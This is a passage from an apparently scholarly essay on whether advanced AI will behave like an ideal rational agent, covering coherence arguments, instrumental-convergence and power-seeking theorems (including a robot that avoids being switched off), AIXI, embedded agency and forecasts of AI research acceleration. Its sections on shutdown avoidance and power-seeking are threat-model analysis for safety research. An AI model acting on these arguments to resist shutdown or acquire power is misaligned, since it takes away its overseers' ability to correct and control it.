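U(h, a) = 1 if the machine would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The machine scores a point at every step, and a machine that acted differently would miss at least one. (The function must also give nothing more after a first departure. Otherwise a machine about to break down could gain by departing once, surviving, and collecting points for longer.)

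The same approach can reconcile the axioms with the behaviour of agents that seem to violate them. Bales describes an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, then the banana for a carrot, then the carrot for an apple. These choices are consistent with the axioms if the agent wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

Shah treats the representation theorem as a compact way of describing choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to choose between. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes gives all 45 answers. If the choices satisfy all the axioms, ten numbers determine every choice between the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get high numbers. Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI could foresee everything. Most of the axioms would not apply there,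 because they concern probabilities, but an AI with a dangerous goal would be just as dangerous, so the danger must come from the goal.

### Starting from an agent that has goals

Some critics replied that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On their reading, Yudkowsky starts from an agent that already cares about outcomes and shows that it will waste resources unless it weighs those outcomes consistently.

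Shah agrees that this version works, but he objects that it assumes an intelligent system will be goal-directed, which is what people wanted it to prove. A goal-directed system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome across varied circumstances. Shah never argued that future AI will lack goals, and he thinks people will probably build systems that have them. That is a prediction about engineers and training methods, so the evidence for it has to come from studying them.

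Some such evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which usually rewards results and so would penalise a system for going round in circles, even though that route maximises some utility function over histories. Shah's counterexample is Google Maps, which plans routes well without trying to acquire anything. One critic answered that a general intelligence would have to build its own model of the world, and that any good enough model would show how useful resources are. This argument is convincing only for a system that already has a goal that resources would help it achieve.

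### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's objection mistakes a question of probability for one of logic, because consistency can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She accepts that an observer can always interpret an agent's behaviour as consistent. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump. But the observer's interpretation may not match what is going on inside the agent.

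In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the program actually wants to find a good membership and save money, and weighs these goals differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. That gives both the program and its developers a reason to change how it chooses. A rival with steadier preferences would also have an advantage over it.

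Grace argues that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed. Her example is a system that hasn't settled how many blue balls a red ball is worth, within a range of ten to fifteen. If it sorts out its preferences, it is more likely to value a red ball at twelve blue ones than to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. A preference for twitching can also be consistent, but a system that starts out caring about money or clicks is unlikely to develop one.

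This is a good argument for a tendency, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency is. Grace points out that people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a companion page on AI Impacts, that for all we know the pressure is often too weak to matter. Shah largely agreed with Grace about systems that already have weak or conflicting goals, but he thought the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all was shakier.

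### Simple utility functions, and what counts as having one

Another reply to Shah is that his utility functions are extremely complicated. With two possible twitches per step, there are 2³⁰⁰ histories after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate utility for each. A utility function that a machine actually stores must be fairly simple, and Shah himself expects that such a machine would usually be goal-directed.

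The appeal to simplicity doesn't cover machines that store no utility function. A robot that twitches at random needs only a random number generator and a motor, so it is simpler than any chess program, even though the utility function that fits its behaviour is enormous. Simplicity also doesn't determine how broad a system's goals are. Bales contrasts limited goals with broad ones, such as one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time. A system with that broad goal could always use more resources.

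The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic difficulty in response to Grace. Her argument depends on preferences inside the system, but she ends up defining these as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. That describes behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. But someone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would ignore cells, tissues and metabolism.

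Another participant answered that a real measure of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that use but still objected to the liver example. Grace's best evidence for inner preferences is a comparison of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically now, but probably won't for long. This makes it plausible that inner conflict is real and affects later behaviour. The comparison doesn't show how to recognise such a conflict in an AI, and the experiments that fit utility functions to language models' choices also start from behaviour.

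### Asking which goals a system will have

The third premise of the exploitation argument, which Bales calls informativeness, is that knowing an AGI will behave as if it maximises expected utility helps us make useful predictions about what it will do. Bales rejects it for the same reason as Shah. The premise could become true if we knew enough about the system's utility function and beliefs. Beliefs matter because a system with strange enough beliefs might do anything in pursuit of an ordinary goal. We might learn about the utility function by studying current training methods, if AGI descends from them, or from general considerations such as simplicity. But the exploitation argument was attractive because it seemed to yield predictions from almost no assumptions, and it loses that advantage if it needs this extra information.

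Once we know which goals a system is likely to have, the mathematics of expected utility may add little. Bales therefore suggests asking directly whether AGIs will be goal-directed in some looser sense, and what they will pursue. He would keep the formal model but use others alongside it. Game theory could describe how AGIs deal with people, institutions and each other. Predictive processing, a model of the mind from cognitive science, might also help.

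### Instrumental convergence

We might be able to predict an AGI's behaviour without knowing its goals if most goals lead to the same behaviour. The idea of instrumental convergence is that some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Omohundro's predictions about resources and self-preservation are an early version, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

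Bostrom goes from saying that certain things would help most agents to saying that most agents will pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

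### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which consist of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between states. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

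A graph smaller than theirs illustrates the main result:

- From the start, a robot can go to Off, where it must stay for ever, or to a corridor.
- From the corridor, it can go to room A or room B, and stay there for ever.

If the robot maximises its long-run average reward, only the place where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 5 and 10 to Off, room A and room B. In two of them, Off has the reward of 10, so the robot should switch itself off. In the other four, one of the rooms has it, so the robot should take the corridor.

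The proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes Off the best place, exchanging the rewards of Off and room A makes room A the best. Each reward function that favours Off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the functions that favour room B add to the number that favour staying on. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that, for any choice of reward values, most ways of assigning them to the states favour the option with more places to end up.

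With n rooms, Off is best in only one of n + 1 cases. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a bound of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a graph with four places to settle, one of them shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the ways to distribute the rewards, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

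POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and V*(s) is the largest total reward it can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

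These results depend on the robot caring about the distant future. If it cared only about its next reward, Off and the corridor would be equally likely to look better. The results also depend on attaching rewards to states, which avoids the problem of the twitching robot because its reward function would be very unusual. If we counted utility functions over complete sequences of actions instead, and equally many sequences began with each action, no first action would be favoured.

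Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they suspect it may be hard to choose rewards that avoid bad incentives. They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They don't establish when an agent that seeks power will take power from others.

### What random desires favour

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. He lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, if she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop to seize more computers. In a single choice between two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is shutdown.

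With three or more options, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, and a toss-up between two results scores about 0.71. When desires are random, the expected utility of a high-scoring act varies more, so it is more likely to be the best option (and also the worst). The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

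For sequences of choices, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping more choices open and towards preserving one's desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the claim that rational agents are biased towards preserving their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is a fair point about what rationality requires, but an expected utility maximiser that foresees the change still has the reason Omohundro gave for preventing it.

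### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He assumes an expected utility maximiser with a random utility function, measures its power by the range of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about, and compares pairs of options in four ways.

| Option A gives more power than option B if | What the agent does |
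|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| A would offer everything B offers, and more, if some outcomes swapped places | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A would extend B's range in every direction after such a swap | is more likely to choose A |

This supports some of Omohundro's predictions. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which has much the same effects as being dead, so survival adds options and removes none. Free information is similar, because the agent can ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the rankings often don't apply to those choices.

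Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In one example, an agent faces four possible outcomes and has one of two kinds of power. The first lets it eliminate one outcome, making the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the agent's expected utility in each case.

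| | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the good one. We can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The prediction of power-seeking is strongest for agents that have a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome they like. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Where many powerful parties compete and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. Gallow's results and Tarsney's are compatible, since they differ mainly in which options they compare and what they let the agent care about. Together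 they give reason to worry that ideal agents would seek power in some situations, but they do not show that ideal agents would do so in general.

### Whether real goals are dangerous enough

None of these theorems shows that real AI systems have random goals. Thorstad examines the usual informal argument, that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. He accepts that some error is likely, but a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The known failures mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

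Thorstad expects systems with a broad understanding of human life to make fewer such mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence of how it would act on a long task. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects to a different step. He argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account in philosophy supports a dangerous version of the thesis.

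### Imperfect agents

Turner and colleagues proved their original theorems only for optimal policies in finite environments, and noted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. The results of Gallow and Tarsney also assume agents that maximise expected utility without error. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies by replacing optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. Roughly, a system is retargetable if changing a setting, such as the reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes.

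The robot in the corridor example shows how a tendency can persist despite mistakes. Suppose the robot heads for the best place only 60% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin between Off and the corridor. Averaged over the six ways of assigning rewards, it takes the corridor with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. A perfect robot would do so with probability 2/3, so a smaller bias remains. However, this depends on the mistakes favouring neither option. If the robot went to Off whenever it failed to find the best place, perhaps because its developers had trained it to stop when confused, it would take the corridor only 40% of the time.

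## What ideal agents require that real machines lack

The robot that finds the best place only 60% of the time lives in a world of four states, and we know how far it falls short. To compare real machines with an ideal agent, we need a description of one that has to learn what its world is like. The most complete is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. It doesn't know how the environment works, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. An environment is computable if some program could simulate it, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards as output. AIXI gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. It drops any program whose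 output doesn't match what it has received so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs that remain.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current step and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q that outputs the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when a reference computer U runs it on the actions a₁ … aₘ. The formula alternates between choosing the best action (max) and averaging over the possible observations and rewards (Σ), so AIXI's plans account for what it will learn as it acts.

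AIXI uses infinitely many hypotheses, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons on each of three turns.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 | 10 |

Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the agent makes the best use of what it learns, starting with the left button has an expected total of about 10.9 and starting with the right button has 10, so it presses left. If that pays 4, program A is ruled out, and B and C have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Two more presses of the left button would pay a certain 8. Pressing right has a 1/3 chance of paying 10, and then 10 again. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the agent goes back to the left button for 4. The expected total is 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 4, or about 9.3,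 so the agent presses right. With only one press remaining, it would have chosen left, because a certain 4 is worth more than a 1/3 chance of 10. The agent explores when it has time to use what it finds out, without a separate instruction to be curious.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights. Other agents can do better in a particular environment. For example, if program C is the true one, an agent that always presses right gets 30, while the agent above gets 24.

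This average is also a proposed measure of machine intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction. If a predictor that already knew the true process would make E errors, Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to make at most about E plus a multiple of √E.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce an output. A computer can only keep running more programs for longer and improve its estimates as results come in.

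Some quantities that no computer can calculate exactly are still limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical research. They proved that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, isn't. One reason is that it is very hard to establish that two actions are equally good, so a program that keeps refining its estimates might switch between them forever. The other is that, for an agent with no fixed lifespan, the original definition of value assumes that the environment never stops producing output. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by defining value one step at a time. The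 resulting agent is limit computable, though there is no limit on how long it might take to get close to the right action.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes a usable version of AIXI that considers a far smaller class of environments and samples possible futures at random instead of checking them all. The agent learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

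### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, or formally on the reference computer U. The choice of U matters little for prediction. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length, so changing U adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's behaviour.

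Their main construction starts from any policy a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a reference computer that gives this environment a large weight. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the punishing environment has a probability of about 95%. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.05, even if it would earn the maximum reward in the ordinary environment. If doing nothing has an expected value of 0.1, AIXI does nothing. It also never learns that the punishment isn't real, because both environments predict the same observations while it follows the policy.

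An AIXI of this kind could correctly predict only every third bit of a sequence, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. The Legg–Hutter score can't be relied on to detect this fault, because it also depends on the choice of reference computer, and under some choices an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, since for each policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a prior under which a version of AIXI with limited time and memory never acts.

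These reference computers are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard computer only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Even with a contrived reference computer, AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the results of the actions it actually takes, and if it cares only about its next reward, no threat of later punishment can deter it. More exploration also helps, but the agent must then try things it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

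Two perfectly rational agents can have the same evidence and the same reward and still act in opposite ways for ever, because neither collects the evidence that would settle their disagreement. This weakens the idea that perfect rationality determines what an agent does. Predicting what such an agent will do requires knowing its starting assumptions as well as its goal.

### Agents that are part of their world

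Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change. Like every real machine, Emmy is an embedded agent.

Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete and accurate hypothesis about it. AIXI learns by discarding hypotheses until the true one dominates, which works only if the true one is among those it starts with. Every hypothesis Emmy can hold is false in some detail, so many of the guarantees for ideal learners don't apply to her. AIXI has a similar problem. It considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

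The world can also alter Emmy, and she can alter herself. AIXI's definition assumes that the same formula will choose all its later actions, whatever happens. AIXI can learn that an action leads to a long run of low rewards, but none of its hypotheses describes the computer that does its reasoning. This complicates the prediction that an ideal agent will protect itself and its goals, because Omohundro's argument depends on the agent being able to foresee changes to its own workings, which AIXI can't represent.

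An ideal reasoner in standard probability theory is also certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so an ideal reasoner that knew the rules would be certain of the answer, even though nobody knows it today. Alexei is logically omniscient, so he may wonder which game he is playing but never what a given game will do next. A real machine needs some way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to work out.

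An agent that reasons about its own choice can choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It can read its own program, which searches for a proof that taking $5 would earn it more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

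1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".
2. If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the $5.
3. P would then be true. Its first half would be correct, and its second half would be about something that never happens, which in standard logic makes it true automatically.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove that this is so. By a result called Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself.

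No engineer expects a robot to leave $10 on the table for this reason, and people easily take the larger note, but the example is a problem for the theory. "Choose the action with the best consequences" has no settled meaning for an agent that can work out what it will do, so more computing power alone would not make the ideal apply to a machine inside the world.

### Attempts to repair the ideal

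Some research tries to let ideal agents reason about each other. An agent can learn to predict other players only if it gives their actual strategies some probability at the start, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when each agent's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the strategies "cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, then always defect" form a set that contains the best replies to its own strategies. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best replies fall outside the set.

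*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program with access to random numbers has more than a given probability of outputting 1. A program that consults the oracle about itself could create a paradox by asking which output is more likely and then producing the other. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with equal odds, so the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often and neither answer is wrong. Agents that share such an oracle can include each other among their hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a computer could approximate these agents in principle.

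Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) corrected and extended the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also found it hard to justify the assumption that all the players use the same oracle. This assumption is more plausible for a single agent modelling itself.

Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour and picks the action that is best now if it goes on to behave as predicted, whereas AIXI plans its whole future again at every step. Each choice improves slightly on Self-AIXI's habits and becomes evidence for its next prediction. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, given a technical condition that they could only conjecture to hold. They also assumed that the agent's true policy was among its hypotheses about itself, and Wyeth and colleagues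 later used a reflective oracle to construct a case where it is. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, then proved near-optimality without the conjectured condition. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two. The full agent is still far too demanding to run.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AIXI's supposed failures as an embedded agent could be proved. They studied the most direct repair, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and the environment's responses together, as one sequence from one source. In an environment that always copies the action, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never learns this rule. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and joint AIXI might never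 produce them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that rescaling its probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment in its class, even against an adversary. The failures many researchers had taken for granted are therefore only partly established. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles are the better approach, but agents that use them still have unlimited computation, so it isn't clear what they imply about a machine that improves itself.

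The most ambitious repair changes what the ideal agent does. Suppose two copies of an AI system play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other copy does, so under standard game theory both should defect. But if each system treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and thinks they will choose alike with probability q, the expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, for defecting. Cooperating is then better if q is above 5/7, about 71%.

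*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of agents that reason like this. These agents have beliefs about whole universes, which include the agents themselves. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, so agents that favour short programs expect others to be somewhat similar to themselves. If the truth is among their hypotheses, the agents settle into a pattern in which each responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way. Still, the theory shows that two reasonable ideals can give opposite predictions about copies of the same AI system, which matters in practice when developers run many copies of one model.

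### How far the theory is from deep learning

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, regard the pretraining of today's language models as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, because it rewards a model for predicting a huge variety of text. Self-AIXI and the agent of Kim and Lee suggest that a good enough predictor could perform most of AIXI's functions. On this view, developers would get a general agent by adding planning and decision-making to the predictor. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current scaffolding and reinforcement learning already do this.

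Genewein and colleagues call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Current models still struggle to learn continually, use very long contexts and plan robustly, and the theory of AIXI has had little influence on how companies build them. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build a modern one. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished model. AIXI is a learning procedure, so its proper counterpart is a network design together with its training method. On a narrow set of tasks, a specialised system might beat AIXI. A superintelligence would also have limits, because the speed of light is finite, measurements are imprecise, and many experiments can't be sped up.

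Real AI systems resemble ideal agents most in prediction and least in their goals. AIXI receives a reward at every step and pursues nothing else, whereas a language model's goal changes from user to user. So even if pretraining brings models closer to ideal prediction, that gives us little reason to expect them to have one stable goal.

### The best program for a limited machine

AIXI's standard ignores the cost of thinking. Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality instead. For a given computer M and a given range of environments E, it asks for the program with the highest expected utility when it runs on M:

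best program = arg max over programs p that M can run of V(p, M, E)

V is the expected utility of what the agent actually does, including the effects of any delay. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists, even if nobody can find it. Resource rationality, a similar idea in cognitive science, explains human rules of thumb as good uses of limited time and attention, where older theories treated them only as mistakes.

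Suppose an agent can choose between a ten-second calculation that finds an action worth 10 and a one-second rule of thumb that finds an action worth 7. Each second of computing subtracts 0.6 from the action's value.

| Method | Value of action | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 4 |
| Rule of thumb | 7 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 6.4 |

Suppose an agent can spend ten seconds on a calculation that yields 10, or one second on a rule of thumb that yields 7. If each second reduces the payoff by one third, the two methods are equally good, since 10 − 10/3 and 7 − 1/3 are both about 6.7. If the loss per second is greater, the agent does better with the rule of thumb, but an observer who ignores time sees it settle for 7 when 10 was available and concludes that it is irrational. If the loss then falls below one third, the agent should switch to the calculation,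 and the same observer might think that its preferences had reversed.

Faster hardware can bring a bounded agent closer to the ideal. On a computer ten times as fast, the calculation has a net value of 9.4 and the rule of thumb 6.94, so the agent should calculate. The extra speed helps on a problem of fixed size, but a more capable system will also take on harder problems, where the full calculation is again too slow.

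An agent that compared its methods before every decision would spend time on the comparison. Bounded optimality avoids an endless regress of such comparisons because it applies to the program as a whole, including how the program decides how long to think.

Under bounded optimality, several predictions of the ideal model change. The best program for a limited machine may keep an exploitable flaw if the resources needed to remove it are more useful elsewhere. Bales argued something similar about money pumps. The program's errors needn't shrink to zero, and a rule of thumb can produce the same error every time. But bounded optimality predicts much less by itself. We would need to know the hardware, the tasks and how much delay matters before we could predict what the best program does, and training may not find that program anyway.

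### World models in imperfect agents

Some conclusions about capable agents hold even when the agents are imperfect. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can pursue many different multi-step goals with bounded regret must have learned a model that predicts how its environment responds to its actions. Bounded regret means that the agent falls short of the best possible performance by no more than a certain amount. The paper also gives algorithms for extracting the model from the agent's policy.

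A simple example shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose a lever opens a door on some fraction of pulls, and a robot will pull it ten times. Beforehand, the robot must choose as its goal either that the door opens at most three times or that it opens more than three times. A robot that is good at achieving its goals has to choose the more likely one. We can then repeat the choice with four instead of three, then five, and so on. From the number at which the robot switches, we can estimate roughly how often it expects the lever to work. A less competent robot might switch in slightly the wrong place, making our estimate rougher. This fits another of the theorem's conclusions, that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

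Kim and Lee's agent comes close to optimal behaviour without building a model of its environment, by predicting only how much reward each action will bring. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about information that someone could recover from an agent's policy and doesn't require a separate component that stores a map of the world. The theorem also applies to agents that succeed at many goals, whereas Kim and Lee's agent maximises a single reward.

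The theorem supports Shah's critic's claim that an agent needs a world model, but it does not support the further claim that an agent with such a model will seek resources. An agent can have an accurate model of its environment and still have gaps in its preferences, take on a new goal with every user, or stop when someone tells it to.

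## Whether fast capability growth leads to ideal agents

No machine can be a perfect rational agent, but machines could still come closer to being one every year. AI systems are improving very quickly, and some people expect this to carry them most of the way. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each period, or even faster.
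2. The growth will continue well beyond human ability.
3. It includes the ability to plan and to pursue goals.
4. As a system becomes more capable, its behaviour departs less from that of a perfect rational agent.

The first three would be enough to make AI very powerful, but concluding that it will be close to ideal requires the fourth, which few published measurements test directly.

### From Good's intelligence explosion to automated research

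In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect continued growth. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

How explosive capability growth would be depends on whether the growth rate itself rises. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems something usually slows the growth long before that, and the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows when this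 would happen in AI research.

Good's loop starts once a machine surpasses people. A weaker loop, in which AI speeds up human researchers, may have started already. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's central estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

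In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI would have to help each researcher for the overall pace to double.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
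3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This fits Cotra's figure, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

METR's assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

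| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI automates | late 2027 |
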